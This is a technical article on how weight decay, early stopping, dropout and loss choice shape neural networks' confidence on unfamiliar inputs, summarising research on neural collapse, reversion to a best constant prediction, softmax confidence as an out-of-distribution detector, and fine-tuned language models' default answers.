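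The prediction at (0, 5) is flat because that input has no component in the direction the training data used. At (1, 5), the logit gap after 100,000 steps is 5.86 and the confidence is 0.997, the same as at (1, 0). Weight decay has removed the second input's effect on the prediction without making the classifier uncertain when that input takes an unfamiliar value. If the second input is a blood marker that was absent in every patient in the training data, the classifier gives the same diagnosis with the same confidence whether a new patient has a high level of the marker or none.

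The Gaussian prior that corresponds to this decay gives w₂ a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 32, and the training data never narrow that distribution. Averaging the predictions over it gives a confidence of about 0.51 at (1, 5). Weight decay keeps only the prior's mean for w₂, so it loses the uncertainty about whether the marker matters.

### Early stopping keeps the starting value

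Without weight decay, w₂ stays at 0.8 no matter when training stops, and the confidence at (0, 5) stays at 0.98. Validation doesn't help, because the validation examples also have x₂ = 0, so their loss is the same for every value of w₂. If the random starting value had been −0.8, the classifier would have been just as confident in the other class.

This may seem to conflict with a well-known result. As Scalia and colleagues note, early stopping and a squared penalty are exactly equivalent for a linear model with a quadratic loss. To see why, look at one direction at a time and write the loss as ½h(w − w*)². Here w* is the weight that fits the data best, and h is the curvature, which in linear regression is the average squared input in that direction. After τ steps of gradient descent the weight is

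w(τ) = w* + (1 − ηh)^τ (w(0) − w*)

With a penalty (λ/2)w² and training to convergence, it is instead

w = w* − λ/(h + λ) · w*

If the initial weight w(0) is zero, early stopping after τ steps and weight decay with penalty λ give the same weight when (1 − ηh)^τ = λ/(h + λ), where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. For small curvatures, λ is roughly 1/(ητ), so stopping earlier corresponds to a stronger penalty. A single λ can match early stopping exactly in one direction, but directions with different curvatures need different penalties. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 10 steps, the matching λ is 0.54 for a curvature of 1 and 0.95 for a curvature of 0.1.

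The curvature is zero in an unused direction, so gradient descent leaves the weight at its initial value, w(0), while any positive penalty brings it to zero. The two methods therefore give the same result only if the weight starts at zero. A multi-layer ReLU network cannot start with all its weights at zero, because the gradients of its hidden layers would be zero and those layers would never learn.

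Early stopping matches a different penalty, (λ/2)(w − w(0))², whatever the starting value. In Bayesian terms, this penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights, a parallel that Scalia and colleagues also draw. Starting w₂ at 0.08 instead of 0.8 would give a confidence of 0.60 at (0, 5), with or without early stopping.

Early stopping can work against weight decay. If the run in the table above ends after 1,000 steps because the validation loss has stopped improving, weight decay has lowered w₂ only from 0.80 to 0.76.

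### Dropout depends on how the unused direction lies

Dropout also leaves w₂ unchanged, since dropping or doubling a zero still gives zero. But it can remove weights in other unused directions, which is clearest with the squared loss.

Let a linear model predict Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, and apply dropout to its inputs, keeping each with probability q. Each input still has the average xᵢ, but now has a variance of xᵢ²(1 − q)/q. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction:

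expected loss = (y − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)² + ((1 − q)/q) Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The second term penalizes each squared weight in proportion to its squared input. For q = 0.5 the factor (1 − q)/q is 1, and for q = 0.9 it is 0.11. An input that is always zero adds nothing to the penalty, so dropout never shrinks its weight.

Now suppose that both inputs vary but always have the same value, like two thermometers in the same room. The training data lie along the direction (1, 1), and (1, −1) is unused. Write the weights as w₁ = a + b and w₂ = a − b. For an input (s, s), the prediction is 2as. It doesn't depend on b, so the ordinary loss has no gradient in that direction. The dropout penalty is

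((1 − q)/q) · s² · (2a² + 2b²)

This does depend on b, and is smallest when b is zero, because dropout itself creates inputs outside the training direction. With q = 0.5, dropping the second of two equal inputs turns (1, 1) into (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1). The training target stays the same, so the model learns not to respond to differences between the thermometers.

Dropout can shrink b much faster than weight decay does. If the average of s² is 1, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, dropout with q = 0.5 multiplies b by 0.9 per step on average. After 50 steps, about half a percent of b is left. But the penalty also applies to a, which in this example reduces the predictions on the training data to two thirds of their correct size. When the thermometers disagree on a new input, the model bases its prediction on their average, without any sign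 that something is wrong.

The starting weights end up as follows in the two cases:

| Training method | Weight on an input that is always zero | Weight along (1, −1) when the data lie along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | shrinks to zero | shrinks to zero |
| Early stopping | keeps its starting value | keeps its starting value |
| Dropout on the inputs | keeps its starting value | shrinks to zero |

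Weight decay has the same effect on all unused directions, but the effect of dropout depends on which quantities the programmer chose as inputs. If the programmer replaced the two temperatures with their average and their difference, the second case would become the first, and dropout would no longer remove the unused weight.

For a classifier's usual loss, the penalty formula holds only approximately, but the weights on an input that is always zero still get no gradient. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) concludes that when data fill only some directions, gradient descent cannot train part of the weights, so the outputs away from the data depend on those weights' starting values. Adding noise in the unused directions constrains these weights but lowers accuracy somewhat. Dropout adds such noise only where the inputs are not zero.

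### Networks with several layers

The argument about w₂ also applies to fully connected networks of any depth. In the first layer, the gradient for the weight from an input to a unit is the input's value times an error signal from the later layers. If the input is always zero, so is the gradient. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) states this result for linear networks trained without decay, and gives the corner pixels of MNIST as an example. The result holds for those pixels only without data augmentation, since shifting the digits could put ink in the corners.

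It also fails for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. These apply the same weights at every position, so the weights that process a bright corner have already been trained on the centre of the image. The training data can therefore leave an input direction unused and still train every weight.

Where untrained weights remain, they can have a large effect. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse networks with d inputs trained on data that leave some directions unused. They train only the first layer and draw its starting weights from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. If half the units respond to an input and half of all directions are unused, then with high probability the output's slope in the unused directions at that input is at least 0.35, however long training lasts.

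Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small change in those directions can flip the predicted class if the unused directions greatly outnumber the hidden units. As d increases, the change needed grows much more slowly than the typical length of an input. The output therefore depends strongly on features about which there were no data, which is the opposite of an ignorance prior. They show that smaller starting weights or a sufficiently strong squared penalty make the network more robust to such changes.

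*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay removes the response to unused directions in deep linear networks. These networks have several layers of weights but no ReLU units. In the paper, they reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has values, as a medical scanner does, and all the training signals lie in a few directions.

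Training has two phases. In the first, the error on the training data falls quickly to a level that depends on λ. In the second, the error stays small while weight decay gradually removes the part of the network that responds to unused directions. This removal takes on the order of log(network width)/(ηλ) steps.

Weight decay helps when the measurements contain noise, which points partly in unused directions. With decay, noise of standard deviation σ causes an error of order σ√s, where s is the number of directions that the signals use. Without decay, the error is at least of order σ(√(d(m − s)/m) − √s) for signals of dimension d and m measurements, if the network fits its training data closely. In one simulation, s was 5, d was 200 and m was 100, which gives 2.2σ with decay and 11.5σ without it, leaving out constant factors.

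In other simulations, stronger decay removed the unwanted response sooner but increased the relative training error, which settled at about ten times λ. Deeper networks also lost the unwanted response faster, which the proof does not explain.

*Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024) finds that weight decay brings the unused part of each weight matrix in a deep linear network to zero. Without decay, the same outcome requires small starting weights. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) studies two-layer nonlinear networks whose inputs vary in every direction, while the correct answer depends on only a few directions. With decay, the first-layer weights converge to those few directions, but in the paper's experiment they did not do so without it. The convergence proof generally requires a large decay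 coefficient λ.

Most directions in photographs are nearly unused, with variance that is small but not zero. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%. Under the regression formula above, decay multiplies the best-fitting weight in a direction with variance h by h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.0005, it keeps 95% of the weight where the variance is 0.01, and 17% where the variance is 0.0001. Decay therefore has most effect where the variance is at or below λ. Laus and colleagues say that their theorem gives no meaningful guidance for nearly unused directions.

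### Neural collapse and unused directions among the features

In image classifiers, the clearest unused directions may lie among the features that the last hidden layer computes. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, usually has 512 of them. If training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the features tend towards a simple arrangement called neural collapse. It has four parts:

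- The features of all training examples in a class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
- After subtracting the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle.
- The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's centred mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

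The centred means of K classes span K − 1 directions. With ten classes and 512 features, this leaves 503 directions in which the class means do not differ.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, use this arrangement to analyse OOD inputs. Their subject is forgetting in networks that learn one set of classes after another, and they propose that forgotten classes behave like classes the network has never seen. Let S be the set of directions spanned by the centred class means. They call a new class OOD if its average feature vector is orthogonal to S. Their theorem then says that, from the step t₀ at which the weights of the last layer line up with the class means,

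average feature(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) × average feature(t₀)

With any positive decay, the average feature of an OOD class therefore goes to zero exponentially, as w₂ did.

The proof starts from the last layer. Once that layer's weights lie in S, changing the part of the features outside S has no effect on the logits, so the loss has no gradient with respect to that part, and only weight decay acts on it.

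The proof assumes that the weights align exactly with the class means from t₀ onwards and that the learning rate is small enough for first-order approximations. It also treats the features as proportional to the weights, but in a ReLU network without biases the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer, so the true decay would be faster than the formula implies. Finally, the argument about gradients concerns training inputs, but the proof applies it to OOD inputs. Because all images share the same weights, an update that moves the features of every training image only within S could still move the features of an unfamiliar image in directions outside S.

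The most important assumption is the definition of OOD, which requires a class's average feature to be orthogonal to S. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, for a collapsed network without last-layer biases, this is equivalent to the average output favouring no class, so the theorem presupposes average uncertainty. Individual predictions can still be confident. If half the images of an unfamiliar class have a logit gap of +6 and half have −6, the average gap is zero and the class counts as OOD, yet the confidence on every image is 0.998.

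Also, only the average of the OOD features decays. By the theorem, their spread also has a part that grows with β, the squared length of the centred class means, and need not vanish. This part lies in S and affects the logits. The part that decays lies outside S, where the last layer has no weights, so its decay cannot lower the confidence, though it would help a detector that measures the length of the features.

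Weight decay can affect confidence in two other ways. It limits the growth of β, which reduces the logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. It also acts on the last layer before the alignment is complete. If the training features have no component in some direction, the last layer's weights in that direction get no gradient, and only decay removes their random starting values. This is the two-coordinate example again, with features in place of inputs. Until decay has removed those values, an OOD input whose features have a component in that direction can have uneven logits only because of the random start.

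Lanzillotta and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar classes are orthogonal to S. They trained a ResNet-18 on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, ten at a time, without returning to earlier classes. Every 100 steps they measured how much of each class mean lay in S. Soon after each switch to new classes, this amount dropped almost to zero for the old classes, as it was for classes the network had not yet trained on. They repeated the test on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and on 200 bird species, using three versions of sequential training. These results support the definition for held-out classes from the same collection of images, but do not test the exponential law, which concerns the part of the features outside S.

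Their settings also suggest that the law would have had little effect. The learning rate was 0.1 and the decay 0.0001, and training on one set of ten classes took about 15,800 steps. The formula predicts a shrinkage of about 15% over those steps, even if collapse were complete from the start. For a vision transformer, another kind of image classifier, they used AdamW with a learning rate and a decay of 0.0001 each. With those settings, a feature would take 69 million steps to halve. In further runs that varied the decay and kept some old examples in training, stronger decay did make features shorter and less variable within classes. They think decay affects old classes both by erasing information outside S and by restraining the growth of the class means.

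### Weight decay before a normalisation layer

Most ResNets have batch normalisation after each convolutional layer, which makes it harder for shrinking the weights to affect the output. Batch normalisation divides each unit's values by their standard deviation over a batch of training examples. If weight decay halves all of a unit's weights, the standard deviation also halves and the result stays the same.

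Weight decay still changes how a layer followed by normalisation learns. *FixNorm* (Zhou, Sun and Zhong, 2021) explains that only the direction of such a layer's weight vector matters, and that each update turns this direction by an amount proportional to η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate. Decay keeps the weights from growing, so their direction turns faster than it otherwise would, and decay acts mainly as a higher learning rate.

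They tested this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs. In one version, they kept weight decay on the last layer but removed it from the convolutional layers, and rescaled the convolutional weights to a constant total length after every step. After they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, this version was as accurate as ordinary training with decay.

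Weights on unused inputs are a partial exception. When a unit feeds into a normalisation layer, its response to an input that was always zero in training depends on the size of that input's weight relative to the other weights. Decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so this ratio falls only if gradient updates rebuild the weights that training uses. Zhou and colleagues found that the total length of the convolutional weights fell quickly at first and then changed slowly for most of training. The ratio would fall little in the first period, because decay shrinks used and unused weights together. In the second, gradient updates largely offset the decay of the used weights while the unused ones keep shrinking, so the ratio falls.

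The last layer has no normalisation after it, so the shrinkage argument applies most directly there. Zhou and colleagues also replaced this layer with one that had no decay, a fixed total weight length and a separate trainable scale. The scale kept growing during training, and accuracy was lower than with a decayed last layer. Capping the scale closed the gap. Decay on the last layer of such a network thus limits the size of the logits, but the same scale multiplies the logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence on OOD inputs, so their experiments cannot show whether decay lowers confidence more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

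## Measurements of trained networks on shifted inputs

The proofs do not cover photographs in an unfamiliar style, which are neither scaled-up training images nor confined to directions that training never used. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured the predictions of trained networks on such inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to move towards the best constant prediction, which is the single output with the lowest average loss over the training data. For a classifier whose classes are equally common, this prediction gives every class the same probability, as an ignorance prior would. However, the predictions of networks trained without weight decay moved in the same way.

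### The best constant prediction for each loss

The best constant depends on the loss:

| Loss | Best constant prediction | Does it express uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers | The class frequencies of the training set | Yes, if no class is much more common than the others |
| Gaussian likelihood, for a predicted mean and variance | The mean and variance of the training labels | Yes, but no more than the spread of the training labels |
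| Squared error | The mean of the training labels | No |

The second row follows from (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ², the loss for regression networks that predict a mean μ and a variance σ². If μ and σ² must be the same for every input, the average loss is lowest when μ is the mean of the labels and σ² is their variance.

Suppose that the houses in a training set cost $300,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000, and that a network predicts the prices of familiar houses to within about $30,000. If its prediction for a castle reverted completely to the best constant, it would be $300,000 give or take $100,000. That prediction would be more uncertain than the one for an ordinary house, but it would still give almost no probability to a price of $5 million. It would reflect the local market but nothing about the building, so it would be more definite than a prediction made in ignorance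 of both.

### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets. Seven consist of images:

- CIFAR-10, with corrupted versions of its photographs as the shifted inputs
- 200 classes of ImageNet, tested on sketches and on artistic renditions of the same classes
- OfficeHome, with product images of furniture for training, and clip art, artworks and ordinary photographs for testing
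- two collections called BREEDS, in which the test images show the same classes but different subclasses
- skin lesions, with patients from different countries in training and testing
- faces labelled by age, with blur added for testing

The eighth consists of Amazon reviews, with different reviewers in training and testing. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

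The OOD score measures how unfamiliar a test set is, using a simple classifier trained to tell it apart from the training data. For images, the classifier used features from a separate network pretrained on ImageNet. The classifier gave each test input a probability of coming from the test set, and the score is the average of these probabilities. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always could.

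For the cross-entropy and Gaussian networks, they measured the distance to the best constant by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For predicted probabilities pᵢ and training frequencies qᵢ, this is

distance = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

With K equally common classes, the distance equals log K minus the entropy of the prediction. A ten-class prediction with confidence 0.95 and the remaining probability spread evenly has a distance of 1.99. The distance falls to 1.36 at confidence 0.8, 0.51 at 0.5, and zero for a uniform prediction. For squared error, the distance is the average squared difference between the prediction and the best constant.

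The distance from the flat prediction fell as the OOD score rose, with all three losses, for images and text, and for artificial and natural shifts. Each network was trained five times from different random starts. A network can follow this trend without getting near the flat prediction. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested fits the trend, but its mean confidence on other image collections was still at least 0.74.

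Some of the evidence is weaker than the overall pattern suggests. The OOD score measures how easily a classifier can tell two sets apart, which doesn't always reflect how hard the second set is for the network. A test set containing only the black cats from the training set would score highly, although the network would handle it well. The distances are averages over whole test sets, so they can fall while some individual predictions remain confident. Kang and colleagues also strengthened the shift in the Amazon data by keeping only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

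### Why the growing variance matters

A classifier may become less confident on unfamiliar inputs simply because they produce smaller logits. Logits near zero give nearly equal class probabilities, regardless of how common each class was in the training data.

The Gaussian networks provide a test of this explanation. In a demonstration, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 as numbers, with a mean and a standard deviation. They then rotated images of the digit 6 by increasing angles and added increasing noise to photographs of cars. The predicted variance increased with the shift. If all outputs had merely shrunk towards zero, the directly predicted standard deviation would have shrunk too, and the network would have looked more certain. Instead, the outputs moved towards the constant values that minimise the training loss when the input is ignored,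 and the constant value for the standard deviation is large.

This also shows that a network's variance output can respond to unfamiliar inputs, even though the loss only trains it to predict label noise around the training inputs. It responds because the best constant output has to cover all the training labels at once.

### How the input's influence fades

Kang and colleagues attribute the reversion to the network's weight matrices. Each layer multiplies its input features by a weight matrix, which in a trained network responds strongly to only a few directions. Suppose a layer responds only to the first coordinate, and its input is (5, 0) for a training image and (3, 4) for an unfamiliar one. Both vectors have length 5 before the layer, but afterwards their lengths are 5 and 3. If five layers in a row each shrink the unfamiliar features by a fifth relative to the training features, their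 relative length falls to about a third of what it was. The network's output then depends mostly on its biases, which are the same for every input.

The measurements agree with each step of this account. In a four-layer network for MNIST and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, the features of rotated digits and noisy photographs were smaller than those of training images in the later layers, and the difference grew with the shift and from layer to layer. A smaller share of the shifted features lay in the directions that the next weight matrix amplified most. Kang and colleagues also set the features at a late layer to zero and computed the output from the remaining layers' biases. That output was close to the best constant prediction for both cross-entropy and squared error.

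A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions. So did smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or no normalisation.

When the classes are unequal in size, the shift towards the biases can change the predicted class. Suppose that 70% of the training examples belong to class A and the rest to class B, and that the biases give A a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in the logits. If an input's features alone give B a lead of 4, the network predicts B with a confidence of 0.96. If the features of an unfamiliar version of that input shrink to a tenth of their size, they give B a lead of only 0.4, and the network predicts A with a confidence of 0.61. Shrinking the features further raises the confidence in A towards 0.70, so from this point on the network becomes more confident as the input becomes less familiar.

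### What the theorem establishes

Kang and colleagues also analyse a simplified case mathematically. The network is a deep two-class ReLU classifier without biases, and its inputs have length at most 1. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no weight decay minimises the exponential loss exp(−y f(x)), where y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the output.

Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by enlarging its weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their proportions settle. Earlier work by other researchers proved that these proportions satisfy the first-order conditions for the following problem:

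minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖² subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i. The quantity being minimised is the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises, so gradient descent can be biased towards small weights without any explicit penalty. In deep and wide networks, this bias favours weight matrices that respond to few directions.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the best solution of this problem, and that a smaller network could also have fitted the data. It then states that every layer j has a single direction that matters for unfamiliar inputs. If the features of OOD inputs have an average component of at most ε along that direction, in any layer, then

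average |f(x)| ≲ C₀ (ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers, C₀ and C₂ are constants, and the symbol ≲ leaves out constant factors. A separate result shows that the features of training inputs stay large.

Even with ε = 0, the bound does not show that OOD outputs are smaller than training outputs. Its second term tends to 1 rather than 0 as L grows, and the constraint in the optimisation problem guarantees only that training outputs have a size of at least 1. For very deep networks, an earlier step of the proof shows only that the strongest direction accounts for at least about 0.71 of the size of a weight matrix, averaged over the layers. This corresponds to half of the sum of the squared weights, so a second direction could be equally strong. The theorem also assumes that OOD features have only a small component along the important direction, a hypothesis that Kang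 and colleagues propose and their measurements support.

Confidence can also stay high when the proportions between the weights settle. In the classifier with one used and one unused input, training without decay leaves the unused weight at 0.8 while the other weight keeps growing, to about 9.2 after 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The unused weight therefore slowly shrinks toward zero relative to the other, but at the point (0, 5) the logit gap is still 4 and the confidence is still 0.98.

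To study the biases, Kang and colleagues add a single bias to the output. They prove that it ends up proportional to the sum of the labels of the "margin points", the training examples that the network classifies by the smallest margin. If the margin points contain the two classes in the same proportions as the whole training set, the bias favours the more common class, as the best constant does. All of these results apply only if training continues towards zero loss, so they give no reason to expect early stopping to cause the reversion.

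### Networks trained without weight decay

The training settings allow a rough comparison between networks with and without explicit weight decay:

| Set-up | Optimiser | Initial learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| ImageNet | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| BREEDS (both) | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
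| Amazon reviews | AdamW | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| OfficeHome | Adam | 0.00005 | 0 |
| Skin lesions | Adam | 0.001 | 0 |
| Faces | Adam | 0.001 | 0 |

Predictions on OfficeHome and the main comparison's only two regression datasets, skin lesions and blurred faces, moved towards the best constant without any weight decay. In the Amazon set-up, weight decay had almost no effect because the learning rate was so low that a weight receiving no gradient would take about 7 million steps to halve. The reversion therefore does not require explicit weight decay.

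The set-ups differ in data, architecture, optimiser and learning rate as well as in weight decay, so comparing them cannot show whether weight decay would have strengthened the reversion. The comparison also gives no evidence about dropout or early stopping, because the listed settings include neither.

Pretraining could complicate the comparison further. If the networks trained without weight decay started from weights that had been trained with it, the earlier decay could still have influenced their features. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, say that earlier findings of this kind concern networks without pretraining. But the training details for the image networks do not include their starting weights, so pretraining remains possible.

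### Inputs that move predictions the other way

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which the predictions moved away from the best constant. In one, they altered images of handwritten digits in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss. The altered digits were easy to tell apart from the training data, yet the predictions for them were further from the best constant than those for ordinary digits. The features of the altered digits were also larger in every layer, perhaps because the alteration had aligned them with the network's weights. Hein and colleagues had likewise raised confidence on noise to 1.00 by altering the noise.

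The other case involved noisy photographs that nobody had designed to mislead the network. When Kang and colleagues blurred photographs of faces, the predictions of a network that estimates age moved towards the best constant. When they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels abruptly, the features grew and the predictions moved away from that constant, with higher ages for noisier faces. They suggest the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

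The network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs thus revert only if those inputs lack the patterns the network responds to. Blur removes such patterns, and noise can add them. Exceptions occurred both with weight decay, in the MNIST set-up, and without it, in the face set-up.

### Confidence as a partial measure of familiarity

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) asked why low softmax confidence can indicate that an input is unfamiliar. Across common image benchmarks, softmax confidence separates out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, and methods designed to detect OOD inputs typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

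Part of their answer concerns the size and direction of the last layer's features. The logit of class i, leaving out the bias, is

‖wᵢ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θᵢ

where z is the feature vector, wᵢ is the weight vector of class i, and θᵢ is the angle between them. They regard ‖z‖ as the strength of the patterns that distinguish the training classes, and the largest cosine as the familiarity of their combination. If the weight vectors have length 1 and spread out evenly, and all classes but the top one have the same logit, the confidence is roughly

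1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

with θ the angle to the top class. For ten classes, a feature vector of length 8 with a cosine of 0.95 gives a confidence of 0.998. Halving its length lowers this to 0.89, and lowering the cosine to 0.5 instead gives 0.94. Both changes together bring the confidence down to 0.56.

Pearce and colleagues found that both quantities tended to be lower for OOD images in ResNet-18 classifiers. Halving ‖z‖ has the same effect on the softmax as halving all the logits, but here the reduction is larger for OOD images than for familiar ones.

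Pearce and colleagues also tested how widely a network can reject inputs that lack distinguishing features. They reduced MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a convolutional network on them, and showed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy, but all had digit-like features. Deeper networks were better at filtering out patterns without such features. In two-dimensional demonstrations, by contrast, most unfamiliar inputs are scaled-up training inputs, and the network has almost no features to extract. Pearce and colleagues therefore argue that such demonstrations are misleading about deep image classifiers.

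Smaller features lower the network's confidence regardless of how the last layer's weight vectors are arranged. Unusual combinations of features reliably lower it only if those vectors are evenly spread, as in neural collapse. To test how much the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed the last layer of a small network in several arrangements and trained the remaining layers on three classes of digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but only the versions with evenly spread vectors or an ordinary trainable last layer were good at separating digits from images of clothing. Networks with nearly identical accuracy can therefore behave very differently on OOD inputs, and a regulariser tuned for accuracy may not improve that behaviour.

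### Where confidence fails as a detector

Pearce and colleagues also estimated why softmax confidence fails to flag some unfamiliar images. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as out-of-distribution sets. They compared two scores, the entropy of the softmax output and an estimate of how common the input's last-layer features were among the training data. The second score can flag any unusual feature vector, even one so large that the softmax gives it high confidence. The difference between the scores therefore estimates how much confident extrapolation and ambiguous training images, which legitimately have low confidence, reduce detection. They attribute whatever the second score still misses to overlap, where an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one.

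| Trained on | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density | Remaining gap to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.074 |

On average, extrapolation accounted for a loss of about 0.04 and overlap for about 0.07. Extrapolation caused most of the loss for digits and clothing, while overlap caused more of it for colour photographs. This split depends on a good estimate of the feature density, because any loss caused by a poor estimate would be counted as overlap.

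If images of a house number and a lorry produce the same feature vector, shrinking the last layer's weights cannot separate them, because they still get the same logits. To separate them, training has to change the features.

Pearce and colleagues also fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. These had almost no overlap, and their softmax entropy reached a mean AUROC of 0.995. They also had a different architecture and much more dissimilar datasets, such as satellite images and photographs of pets, so pretraining may not be the only cause. A more accurate pretrained network does not always detect OOD inputs better. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) report that later versions of the models in torchvision, a widely used software library, are more accurate but much worse at this task. They explain this by analysing the largest logits.

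Pearce and colleagues stress that their results do not concern whether the probabilities are well calibrated.

### Reversion and confident extrapolation in the same network

These measurements seem to contradict the theorem that a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 as inputs grow. Rocha and colleagues suggest that the two results apply to different kinds of network. In their account, reversion occurs where a softmax limits the outputs, normalisation layers limit the features, and high-dimensional inputs drive the network towards its biases. Predictions diverge in regression networks with few inputs, unlimited outputs and no normalisation.

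They support this division with argument rather than an experiment, and part of it doesn't fit the evidence. A softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but that range includes a confidence of 1, which is as far as possible from the flat prediction. Normalisation also seems unnecessary, since Kang, Setlur and colleagues found similar trends in features and biases without it. The regression networks for skin lesions and faces had no softmax and still reverted.

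Confidence depends more on the kind of shift. When the input to a ReLU network without biases grows by some factor, the output grows by the same factor. Suppose an unfamiliar image of ordinary brightness has almost no component in the directions the network uses, so the gap between its two logits is 0.01. The confidence is then 0.5025. Multiplying the pixels by 1,000 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. The theorem on reversion excludes the brightened image by limiting the length of inputs to 1.

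Rocha and colleagues also point out that a network that reverts to a constant has learned the relation between input and output no better than one that extrapolates in a straight line. They consider the constant more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible average than an absurdly large number. This applies most clearly to regression networks without a variance output, which give no sign that the average is a guess.

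### The loss determines whether a network abstains

Reversion to the best constant output can make a network cautious if that output is a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which the network either classifies an image or abstains. The reward is +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining.

One network learned to predict the reward for each option by minimising the squared error, and the program chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any given class is

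0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it abstains. A second network was an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy. Abstaining is never the correct label for a training image, so this network picks a class if it reverts to its best constant prediction.

On CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS collections, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the shift increased, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained. Their average rewards were similar on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's was higher on shifted images, by a margin that grew with the shift. Its performance was fairly close to that of a reference method with access to the shifted test data.

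The classifier did not abstain, but its probabilities may still have indicated when it should. Choosing a top class with probability p earns 5p − 4 on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 0.8. A program could also abstain by applying this threshold to the classifier's confidence. The reference method did much the same, after using the shifted data to correct the classifier's probabilities. The comparison does show that networks with similar performance on familiar images can make opposite decisions on unfamiliar ones because they were trained with different losses.

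### Language models and unfamiliar questions

Large language models are pretrained on a broad collection of text and then fine-tuned on a narrower set of examples. Kang and colleagues found that a model's default answer to an unfamiliar question depends on the fine-tuning examples that require knowledge the pretrained model lacks. The model cannot work out the right answers to these examples, but it can reduce its loss by learning which kinds of answer they usually have. It then gives the same kinds of answer to other unfamiliar questions. This default is again a best constant prediction, but only over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

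They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights, and varied only the treatment of the unfamiliar examples in training. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They rated a question as more unfamiliar the lower the probability the pretrained model gave to its correct answer. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached a quarter for each letter, while the second's approached half for B and half for C, leaving almost no probability for A or D.

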